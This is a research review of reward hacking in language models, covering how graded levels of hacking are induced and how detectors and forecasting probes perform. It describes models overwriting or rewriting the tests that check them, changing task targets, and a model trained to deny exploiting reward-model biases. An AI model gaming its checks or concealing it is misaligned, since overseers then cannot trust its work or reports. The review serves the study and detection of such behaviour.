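EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failure that persisted despite many changes to training. The researchers collected about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type works on its own deliberately weak checker, and a secure checker tests whether a program really solves the problem. Some exploits only require adding a certain comment to the code. Every problem description includes a hint disguised as a specification, log or error message.

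The researchers mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and sometimes let the model try again after feedback. Hacking increased very slowly or not at all unless they told the models to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the weak and secure checkers' rewards grew five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the weak checkers missed.

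EleutherAI's researchers then fine-tuned models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, were about equally able to cheat, each finding about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The researchers suspect that in Qwen 3 models, hacking learned on one coding problem tends not to carry over to others.

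Qwen 3 can learn to reward hack, however. Wu and Tang trained the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters on coding problems where the policy could overwrite the function that tests its program, and the trained policies hacked 79.0% and 75.2% of the time. The same exploit worked on every one of these problems, whereas EleutherAI's 26 checkers each required a different one. This fits EleutherAI's suspicion, since a model that doesn't generalise from one exploit to another can still learn an exploit that never changes. But the two groups also used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

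GPT-OSS hacked more readily than the other model in EleutherAI's experiment, but less readily than Olmo 3 in work at the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 invented documents that described three ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained each model by reinforcement learning with two seeds, without mentioning the cheats in the prompts. The two models from Olmo 3, a fully open family, learned to hack with both seeds, while the two GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack with either.

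The agreement between seeds suggests that this split is not due to chance. It may not be due to the model family either, because the Olmo models had not been post-trained, while the GPT-OSS models were OpenAI's finished releases. Through a configuration mistake, the researchers also trained the same models with prompts that described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to hack in these runs, so the GPT-OSS models were capable of learning it.

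Hacking rates can also differ between models from the same company. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared three Qwen models after identical training and found that their hacking rates on a separate programming benchmark varied substantially. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.03 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Experimenters therefore can't assign each model family a fixed susceptibility and use it to convert doses from one model to another.

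### Seven attempts to make stalling pay

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes how one researcher tried to get a policy to hack by increasing the incentive. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model that had first learned to play the word game Wordle from a scripted teacher. The flawed reward gave points for green tiles (correct letter, right place) and yellow tiles (correct letter, wrong place), so a policy could exploit it by collecting tiles instead of solving the game. The researcher measured real quality with a score that gives more credit for faster solutions.

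In the first four attempts, the reward was an average per turn, and exploiting it earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing well. Some of the policies got better at Wordle instead; the fourth solved 68% of its games, compared with 57.5% before training. In the sixth attempt, yellow tiles earned more than green ones and the reward added up over the whole game. A policy that stalled could collect 3.2 to 3.4, while a fast solver got 2.0 to 2.1, an advantage of about 1.2 for stalling.

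This seemed to work at first: between about the 60th and 80th GRPO group, the average game lengthened to 5.38 turns and then to 6.00. By group 100, when training ended, it had fallen to 3.75 turns. The finished policy's average reward per turn was no higher than before training. A seventh attempt without the KL penalty also failed.

The researcher attributes the failures to a combination of causes: the starting policy was already good, the KL penalty kept the policy close to it, the policy learned only from its own games, and the early rewards were averages. The averages can't explain the last two failures, and the KL penalty can't explain the seventh.

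A more specific explanation is that the policy never got close to the advantage of 1.2. That figure is for a policy that stalls by picking words for their yellow tiles. In 200 games played by the starting policy, those that lasted six turns earned about 2.00 on average, no more than a fast solver gets. Stalling would have beaten fast solving only once the policy had also learned which words to choose. Longer games did earn more than shorter ones in this sample, but the secret word varied between games. GRPO compares only games with the same secret word, and the difference may have been smaller among those. Training may therefore have had little to reinforce, even though the best possible exploit would have earned a very high reward.

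The temporary stalling may also have been noise. Each group in the researcher's set-up had eight games, and the three averages correspond to exactly 43, 48 and 30 turns over eight games, which suggests that each comes from a single group. The starting policy needed about five turns per game, so one hard word could account for an average of 6.00 and one easy word for 3.75. A hundred groups are also only 800 games, about 1% of the responses in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

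### Hacking that falls and rises again

The retreat in Wu and Tang's experiment is much better established. Their main policies were Phi-4-mini-instruct (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion). A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The policies could overwrite the tests, though nothing in the prompt suggested it.

For roughly the first ten steps, a large share of the answers overwrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the policies' own programs did not pass the new tests. Over the next 15 steps, the policies tried to solve the problems instead but rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they overwrote the tests again, this time with print statements, which cannot fail. By the end, Phi hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. Wu and Tang observed these three phases with five seeds for each model. This agreement is plausible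 because the policies tried to overwrite tests from the first step, so the outcome depended less on a lucky discovery than in Su's run.

Wu and Tang suspected that the policies returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. They tested this with easier problems. Phi then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, from 50 down to 10. Lower limits shortened the retreat from hacking in both models. This is a separate dose-response relationship, in which the dose is the supply of honest reward and the response is the timing of the hacking.

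An early checkpoint's label depends on whether the experimenters count attempted or successful hacks. A policy at step 5 tries to overwrite the tests more often than one at step 20, but neither succeeds often. Widely spaced checkpoints could also miss most of the drop in attempts, so that hacking appears to rise steadily.

Golechha and colleagues saw a different kind of fall in a number of long runs, where the policy learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it later learned to hack again, more robustly. They have no explanation for this and suspect it may just be a malfunction of reinforcement learning. A policy with almost no reward can't be solving many of the tasks either, so a fall in the prevalence of hacking doesn't by itself show that the policy has become more honest. Experimenters need the clean score from the same checkpoint to tell whether the policy has returned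 to honest work or broken down.

### What single runs and faulty code can hide

Prime Intellect varied the planted word, the difficulty of the visible task, how partial scores were combined, the system prompt and, in one comparison, the size of the model. The results include no repeats with different seeds, which matters most for the system prompts. The table shows when Llama 3.2's use of the planted word "silver" rose sharply.

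| System prompt | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | step 64 | step 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | step 41 | step 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring pattern | step 51 | not within 100 steps |

The ban on metals sped up hacking in both models, perhaps because it primed related words, as Prime Intellect suggests. Permission to optimise sped up hacking in the smaller model and seemed to prevent it in the larger one. The difference could be a real effect of size or an unlucky seed. The closest thing to a repeat is a run from the difficulty experiments, in which "silver" reached half of the answers at step 58. If its settings matched those of the 64-step run, which is plausible, then repeats can differ by at least six steps. Some of the settings Prime Intellect compares differ by only four to seven steps. A run cost $0.64 and took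 half an hour, so ten repeats of each setting would have been affordable.

In the Wordle project, a hacking result did not reappear when the researcher repeated the training. After reinforcement learning had failed, the researcher fine-tuned the model on games played by a script that collected tiles for four turns and then played to win. The policy earned more proxy reward while its quality score fell by 0.051, which met the researcher's criterion for hacking. The weights were not saved, because the researcher's Google Drive was almost full. Two more runs of the same recipe changed the quality score by −0.002 and +0.002, and the researcher withdrew the result.

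The original evaluation made such a fluke more likely because it used a single random number generator to pick both the secret words and the policy's guesses. Policies that took different numbers of turns therefore faced different words, which added noise to every comparison. The later evaluations gave all policies the same 200 words. If the file had not been lost, the researcher might never have repeated the run, and a policy with no measurable loss of quality would still be labeled a hacker.

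Software problems also influence which models researchers study. EleutherAI's team had trouble finding a set-up that could train both Gemma and Qwen models. In later work on early warning signs, the team switched from reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning, partly because of persistent compatibility problems with GPT-OSS and partly because fine-tuning produced a much more predictable learning curve. Even with fine-tuning, the first checkpoint produced only two successful exploits in about 10,000 attempts, and four types of exploit did not appear until the fourth checkpoint they measured.

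## Other ways to build a graded series: data mixtures and weight merging

Many of these runs failed because they relied on the policy to discover and adopt an exploit on its own. Experimenters can avoid this by training a model on data with a known proportion of hacking examples, or by adding to a clean model a known fraction of the weight changes that turned it into one that hacks. Both methods let experimenters set the proportion or fraction exactly, but the amount of hacking doesn't always track it.

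### Mixing finished answers

The simplest series needs no further training. Experimenters take a clean policy and a hacked one, have both answer the same prompts, and draw a share w of the answers from the hacked policy. If the clean policy hacks 1% of the time and the hacked one 95%, then

prevalence = (1 − w) × 1% + w × 95%

Half-and-half mixing gives 48%, and any other level between 1% and 95% is just as easy to produce and repeat.

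However, the percentage describes a set of answers. No single model here hacks 48% of the time, so a detector that reads internal activations or training logs has no intermediate model to examine. The set also contains no partial hacks, such as a good answer with one sentence of self-praise, unless one of the two policies writes them.

The test is also too easy, because any detector that separates the two extremes on average will rank all the mixtures correctly, given enough answers. If a detector gives the clean policy's answers an average score of s₀ and the hacked policy's answers s₁, a mixture's average is (1 − w)s₀ + w·s₁, a straight line from one to the other. This is true even of a detector that responds only to the greater length of the hacked policy's answers. Such mixtures are better suited to estimating how many hacked answers a dataset contains.

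### Fine-tuning on a mixture

Experimenters can get one model per level by training each model to imitate a different mixture of hacked and ordinary answers. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% hacked examples. The hacked answers came from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of low-stakes tasks in which an assistant games a stated grading criterion. The ordinary answers came from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers. Each version is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged original model.

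Their monitor uses the activations in a model's last four layers as the model writes an answer. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many, processes the activations at every token. A simple classifier then estimates the probability that they came from the 100% adapter rather than the 0% one. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and layers, and labels the answer a hack if the average is at least 0.5. The researchers trained the monitor only on these two adapters, not on the other four.

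The average score rose with the share of hacked examples in all three model families. The rise was roughly monotone for Falcon and Llama, while Qwen's scores levelled off at higher shares. A graded detector should produce this pattern, and the monitor produced it after training only on hacked/clean labels.

The researchers also compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the same answers. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of the monitor's alarms that were correct and the share of hacks it caught.

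| Hacked examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each adapter hacks. The perfect scores in the top row probably mean only that neither the monitor nor GPT-4o found any hacks, in which case the usual formula is undefined and F1 is set to 1.000 by convention. The other rows can be compared with a monitor that labels every answer a hack. If a share h of the answers really are hacks, that monitor's F1 for hacks is 2h/(1 + h), which is 0.89 at h = 80% but only 0.10 at h = 5%. An F1 of 0.9 is therefore impressive only if the adapter seldom hacks. Qwen's lowest score is for the 100% adapter, one of the two on which the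 researchers trained its monitor.

### Hacking or exposure to the data

The monitor may have learned to recognize the training data rather than hacking. Its classifier learned to identify which adapter produced an activation, so an honest answer from the 100% adapter still counted as an example of hacking. The two datasets also differ in topic, style and format. As the share of School of Reward Hacks rises, the share of Alpaca falls, so a monitor that responded only to traces of Alpaca, with a score that rose as they faded, could produce the same curve. Wilhelm and colleagues themselves call the score a signal of "reward-hacking exposure".

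Harmless training data does leave such traces. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, mixed general chat data into the training of models with planted biases. On mathematics problems, 11.1% of these models' written reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

Two further comparisons could separate hacking from exposure to the School of Reward Hacks tasks. First, the monitor should score an adapter's hacking answers higher than the same adapter's other answers. Second, experimenters could train another series of adapters on honest answers to the same tasks, in the same proportions. If the scores rose just as much for these adapters, the monitor would be measuring exposure.

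The same adapter can score differently depending on how the model answers. Prompting the 5% and 10% adapters to reason before answering raised the scores for Llama and Falcon, while Qwen's changed less or fell. A series built this way therefore needs a fixed answer format as well as a fixed mixture.

### When more hacked data has less effect

A larger share of hacked examples can also have a smaller effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, including hacked ones from School of Reward Hacks. Each hacked example came with an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The rest were the original model's own answers to other tasks from the same dataset, with an ordinary assistant prompt. They then asked the trained model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers. An answer had to be harmful or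 hostile to count, and an attempt to game a grade was not enough.

The original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the grading-script instruction. The rate was 6.7% after training on hacked examples alone, and 15.7% after training on mixtures with 20% or 27% hacked examples. With those mixtures, the rate stayed near 4% under the ordinary prompt. The researchers used each run's highest rate, which inflates the figures somewhat, but they did so for every share of hacked examples.

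They explain the pattern with a small regression model. If every training example contains both the task and the instruction, nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the bad behaviour, and training tends to attribute it to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the instruction settle the matter, so the model learns to misbehave when it sees the instruction. In the regression model, the strength of the learned behaviour when the instruction is present is

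1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + m × C))

P and C are the numbers of hacked and clean examples, and m measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the hacked ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the instruction, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, perfectly matched clean data and 30,000 examples in total, the strength is 17% when 1% of the examples are hacked, 81% when 30% are, and 3% when all are.

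A related experiment closely followed this pattern. Clarke and colleagues trained models on lists of numbers, varying the share that came from a model instructed to speak German. Those lists always appeared with the name Michael. The trained models responded in German to prompts mentioning Michael 0% of the time when none of the lists came from that model, 58.7% when 30% did, and 0% when all did.

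This shows that a mixture percentage can be a poor measure of dose when some cue distinguishes the two kinds of data. In the mixtures of Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, the stated grading criterion could have been such a cue, because ordinary Alpaca tasks rarely come with one. When Clarke and colleagues used Alpaca as their clean data, the misalignment rate at 20% hacked examples was 9.7%, so the effect was weaker but probably still present. Their reward-hacking experiment measured broader misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that hacking itself is most common at an intermediate mixture.

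The kind of clean data can matter more than the number of hacked examples. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model trained on equal parts hacked and harmless examples scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking on new tasks, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the 605 hacked examples before training changed the score by 0.2 points, while replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21 points. Both changes remove a quarter of the hacks, so the two models would get the same grade if they were graded only by the number of hacked examples.

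### A one-percent dose that grew

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can change the level completely. In *Countdown-Code*, the model can edit two files. One contains an arithmetic puzzle, such as reaching 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the other contains the test that checks the solution. A hack is any answer that passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

The contamination was accidental. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 example solutions and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an honest one. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these were hacks. After training on the kept solutions, the models still hacked close to 0% of the time, but most began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, hacked more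 than 96% of the time by the end.

A control run shows that the hacked examples caused the hacking. When the researchers removed them before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

The timing roughly fits the exposure formula of Lyu and colleagues. If the policy copied the exploit at its 1.2% rate and each step contained 256 answers, about three hacks per step would earn a reward, and the formula would predict onset around step 90. The agreement may be partly luck, because the copying rate is an assumption and the two training recipes differ.

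The same dose had very different effects on other models. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers then varied the dose for three small models, using 2,000 examples of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking started latest at the 5% dose in all three. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% at every dose, so the dose changed only the timing. At the 5% dose, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. The two larger doses took both models to between 45% and 52%. The 5% dose therefore produced a different level of hacking in each model, while the 10% and 20% doses produced nearly the same level within each model.

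Two comparisons suggest that the honest examples also matter. Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on nearly 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. The larger set contained more hacks but also many more honest solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning with no example solutions, compared with 19% for what appears to be the same model after the 5% dose. The right baseline for such a series is therefore a model trained on 2,000 honest examples, not an untrained one.

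The examples also determined which hack appeared. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, never edited the test and instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. A detector that watches for edits to the test file would flag the first model almost every time but miss the second model's hacks.

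### Scaling the change in a model's weights

Weight merging provides intermediate models without training each one. Experimenters train one altered model and then average its weights with those of the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

The merged model is the original model at q = 0 and the altered one at q = 1. If the alteration is an adapter, merging multiplies the adapter's contribution by q. One training run can supply any number of levels. Each level is a working model whose activations a detector can read.

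The theory of the KL penalty suggests what to expect. Suppose that merging also interpolates the logarithms of the models' response probabilities, which is at best an approximation. For a policy that has reached its optimum under a KL penalty, the odds of self-praise would then be

starting odds × exp(q × α/β)

so q would scale the dose α/β directly. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, merging the policy trained at α = 1.0 with q = 0.3 or 0.5 would reproduce the 17% and 60% that bonuses of 0.3 and 0.5 gave. At q = 0.8 prevalence would already be 97%, so the top fifth of the range would be almost flat.

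Wang, Bau and Wallace measured such a curve for planted demographic biases, which differ from reward hacking but raise the same calibration problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make one of three mistakes on multiple-choice medical questions, such as choosing aggressive treatment whenever the patient was young. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other.

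For one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers was 72% at q = 1 and 74% to 76% as q fell to 0.8. On a test set of 50 questions, these rates differ by only one or two answers. The rate fell below 60%, the researchers' minimum for a successfully planted bias, only at q = 0.6 and lower. The original model already chose the aggressive option about 30% of the time, so the usable scale runs from roughly 30% to 75%. For the other two biases, the rates barely fell until q went below 0.6.

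Merging therefore changes the weights smoothly but not the behaviour, so experimenters have to measure the behaviour rate at many values of q and use that rate, not q, as the label. The flat stretch between q = 0.8 and q = 1 is still useful for testing monitors. The weight change grows by a quarter over that range while the behaviour stays about the same, so a monitor whose score rises there is probably tracking the weight change and not the behaviour.

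Merging also restored some of the accuracy lost in training. As q fell from 1, the age-bias model's accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. This makes the merged models more realistic, but it also makes harm harder to measure, because general competence changes along with the bias.

Merging also does not replace repeated training. All the merged models in a series share the peculiarities of one altered model, and a different training run may give a different curve. Planting the bias was also unreliable. Only 8 of the 36 DPO runs for the age bias (12 combinations of settings, with three seeds each) produced enough biased answers about young patients without producing too many about older ones.

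### Equal behaviour, unequal detectability

Two models can show a behaviour equally often and still differ in how easily an interpretability tool finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reported that the results of these tools depend strongly on how researchers trained the models. Its test models had harmless quirks, such as giving false advice about baking cakes, and the researchers planted each quirk using up to seven training recipes.

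Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. Two of the cake models showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other had begun to repeat itself. Cake-related words appeared more often in the logit lens output of the model that still worked normally. Across all 19 models, one trained on preference pairs outscored one trained by imitation on this tool 96% of the time, after adjusting for differences between quirks. A detector could therefore score two models differently because of their training recipes, even if they hacked the same amount.

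The difference can't be corrected with a single factor. Results from a second tool, which describes activations in sentences, had no clear relation to how well the models had kept their general abilities. The medical models gave mixed results too. Among those with a bias about race, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more of the bias in models with better medical accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49). Among those with a bias about gender, it revealed less in models with better conversational skills (−0.40). A hidden cause can produce correlations like these. In another set of models, the more capable ones seemed easier to audit even for an agent that saw only ten of their answers, because simple planted rules were both easier to guess and less damaging to the model.

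How easily a bias can be detected also depends on the planted feature. The medical models used the patient's race in their written reasoning for 79% of their race-biased answers, but used age for only 9% of their age-biased ones. A detector that reads the reasoning would easily find the race bias and almost always miss the age bias, even if both affected answers equally often.

An open model with many planted preferences lets researchers track exploitation and detectability separately through training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model that Anthropic had used in an auditing exercise. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in every recipe. They then used DPO to favour answers that exploited more of these biases,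 holding out five biases from this stage. Finally, they trained the model to deny exploiting the biases when questioned.

At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the exploitation rate for each of ten biases, including five that were held out. They used 100 prompts per bias, all with an obvious opportunity to exploit it, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

| Checkpoint | Exploitation of trained biases | Exploitation of held-out biases | Confessions under automated questioning |
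|---|---|---|---|
| After the documents | baseline | baseline | frequent |
| After DPO | higher | higher | frequent |
| After training to deny it | about the same as after DPO | about the same as after DPO | near zero |

The researchers also tried training the model to imitate high-scoring answers instead of using DPO. The model then exploited the trained biases more, but its exploitation of the held-out ones fell below the baseline. The researchers suspect that their filter had left in some answers that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, and that the model learned to do the same. An average over all ten biases would hide this difference, so a graded label for such a model needs a separate rate for each bias.

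The last two checkpoints exploit the biases about equally but differ greatly in how much they admit. Hoffend compared them in *When Are Concealment Features Learned?* and found that features associated with deflecting questions appeared in the activations only after the model had learned to deny its behaviour. A detector built on those features would not flag the DPO checkpoint, although that checkpoint exploits the biases about as often as the final model does.

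## Testing detectors against graded ground truth

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on whether a single response is a hack, and occasionally on when hacking began or will begin. The mixture monitor comes closest to being tested on how much a policy hacks, because its average score rose with the share of hacked training examples, but its F1 scores were also based on hacked/clean verdicts.

The hacked/clean label is standard even in large collections. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined material from eleven public datasets into 92,761 examples. They sorted the hacks into six categories, from padding an answer to rewriting the code that computes the reward, and warned against reading these as a scale of severity. They then had six general-purpose language models estimate the probability that each of about 5,000 responses was a hack. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash,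 reached an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it gave a random hack a higher score than a random clean response about 96% of the time. On long transcripts of models using tools, four of the stronger models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other material. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tracks its detector's performance through training, but it too labels each response as either hacked or clean, and it reports F1 scores.

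A detector can rank responses fairly well and still greatly overestimate prevalence. GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 0.817 but flagged 35.3% of the clean responses at the usual threshold. If that rate held, the estimated prevalence for a policy that never hacks would be about 35%.

### Finding the step at which hacking began

Because the onsets in CHERRL are known, Wang, Hao and colleagues could use its runs to test whether a detector can find when hacking began. They built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for sampling responses, counting phrases and running Python code. It works from a training log with the prompts, rubrics, responses and proxy rewards, but not the clean scores or bonuses. The agent compares early and late checkpoints, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread.

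The researchers tested RHDA on six CHERRL runs that led to hacking, all with α = 0.5. The reference onset is the step at which the gap between proxy reward and clean score and the shortcut's prevalence among top-scoring responses have both passed set thresholds. Other reasonable thresholds give a range of onsets. The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with two monitors that check the policy's written reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps. The last column of the table is the square root of the average variance between repeated trials on four of the runs.

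| Detector | Total error (steps) | Error beyond the reference ranges | Runs missed | Spread between trials (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA-Plus (Qwen3.5-plus) | 120 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| RHDA-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 | not given |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | not given |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | 14 |
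| Reasoning monitor | 217 in three runs | 172 | 3 | 164 |
| Reasoning monitor with proxy rewards | 300 in three runs | 255 | 3 | 119 |

The reference onsets lie between steps 68 and 478, so guessing the same step for every run would give a total error of at least 964 steps. RHDA-Plus had a total error of 120 steps, 82 of which came from a run with a planted preference for a certain format. In that run, the shortcut spread so gradually that the reference range extends from step 301 to step 443. Both reasoning monitors missed all three runs on medical questions. They evaluate each sampled step separately, so they can't detect that a harmless-looking closing sentence has become much more common.

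RHDA's lead over the coding agents is less certain. Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus uses the same language model as RHDA-Plus, and one run accounted for 104 of Claude Code's 198 steps of error. Without that run, Claude Code's total error would be 94 steps and RHDA-Plus's would be 104, although RHDA-Plus would still have the smaller error beyond the reference ranges. Consistency between trials doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Claude Code with Opus had the smallest spread but placed the onset in the format run 180 steps too early.

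Some detectors found roughly the right step but identified the wrong shortcut. In the medical run that rewarded self-praise, RHDA-397B was off by one step but identified a formatting template as the shortcut. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, it was 15 steps late and identified growing length. RHDA-Plus also identified length in a run that rewarded certain closing phrases, although its evidence included the phrase "feel free". Several features of a policy's responses may change at about the same time, so a detector can find roughly when the shortcut emerged by detecting a side effect. This is enough to raise an alarm but not to estimate the shortcut's prevalence, because the side effect may be more or less common than the shortcut.

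The test also left out CHERRL's two clean runs, in which the planted preference never led to hacking, so RHDA's false-alarm rate is unknown. The test scores only when hacking starts, not how common it becomes. If hacking starts at the same time in two policies but levels off at 30% prevalence in one and reaches 95% in the other, RHDA would get full marks for giving the same answer for both.

### Forecasting hacking while it is still rare

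In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tried to predict hacking by questioning the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems with incomplete tests, which a program could pass in three illegitimate ways, such as returning an object that Python treats as equal to everything. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

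At each checkpoint, the policy answered three questions about each hack in a fixed set: whether the program solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there is a mechanism that would let it pass the test while failing the task. Two other language models rated each answer from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacks for which the policy earned at least 4 on all three questions.

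The probe score passed 0.35 around step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began about 40 steps later, around step 164. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the curves, but they report that the score also passed nearby thresholds before sustained hacking began. Sustained hacking began sooner when the score was higher, within about 20 steps at 0.55 but after more than 60 steps at 0.15.

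The score also predicted how common hacking would become. The next table covers 200 checkpoints from before onset and gives the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Probe score | Current hack rate below 5% | Current hack rate 5–15% | Current hack rate 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hardly hacked but had a high probe score went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score. This is the best evidence so far that a detector can give some information about the amount of hacking before it is visible. However, probe scores and hack rates both rise during training, so a checkpoint with a high score probably also comes later in training. The table controls for the current hack rate but not for the training step, and a forecast based on the step number alone might do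 nearly as well. A fairer test would use runs in which hacking starts at widely different steps.

The probe score is a poor measure of how often a policy currently hacks. At about step 180, when the policy hacked 40% of the time, Beigi and colleagues switched its reward to the complete tests. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. The score was still informative, because when they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. It seems to reflect what the policy has learned about exploiting the tests, even when it isn't exploiting them. The relation between probe score and hack rate also differs between models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both ended training with a hack rate of 48%, but their probe scores were 0.62 and 0.82.

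### Rare exploits: poor estimates, useful trends

To estimate how often a model would use rare exploits, EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with openings written by a "donor", a copy of the model fine-tuned on exploits. Suppose the donor writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the original model would write it once in a million. An exploit that follows this opening then counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

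This correction is right on average, but at the first checkpoint it gave an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, when the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. At a later checkpoint it gave 1.4, which is impossible for a probability, when the measured rate was 0.35.

The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful. The researchers used it to predict whether a model would ever use a given type of exploit more than 10% of the time, which happened in six of 16 cases. With two checkpoints, the slope had an AUROC of 0.90, which corresponds to correctly ranking 54 of the 60 possible pairs of a case where this happened and a case where it didn't. With three, it ranked all 60 correctly. When the openings came from a different model's donor, the AUROC was only 0.63 with two checkpoints and 0.82 with three.

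This test was easy, as the researchers acknowledge. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models they had not trained on exploits, and only two came from the model that learned to exploit, so the slope mainly had to distinguish two kinds of training data. The training was also ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

### Why the training log is not enough

All these detectors use some information about which responses are really good. Moya and colleagues prove that such information is necessary when a verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones. They assume that a detector has access to every prompt, response and verdict from training, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but has no other information about correctness.

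The proof compares a world where every response the verifier accepts is correct with a second world where some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the policy receives the same rewards and training produces the same records with the same probabilities. A detector that relies only on the record must therefore flag runs equally often in both worlds. If it catches 90% of the hacking runs in the second world, it also falsely flags 90% of the runs in the first. Even given that some accepted responses are hacks, a detector can't guarantee better than a coin flip on whether a particular accepted response is one of them.

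When the judge rewards self-praise, a log can show that self-praise is spreading but not that it is unwanted, since users may have asked for answers that vouch for themselves. More logging doesn't help, because it gives no reason to rule out either possibility.

Real detectors get that reason from outside the record. RHDA relies on a language model's general knowledge of what a good answer looks like. Beigi and colleagues used complete tests to select the hacks for their questions, and EleutherAI had a secure checker. Moya and colleagues suggest audits, which reveal whether particular accepted responses are correct. Experimenters who plant a preference know which feature earns an undeserved bonus. A detector trained on their labels learns some of what they know, but this may not apply to a different judge's flaw.

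### What a graded test would measure

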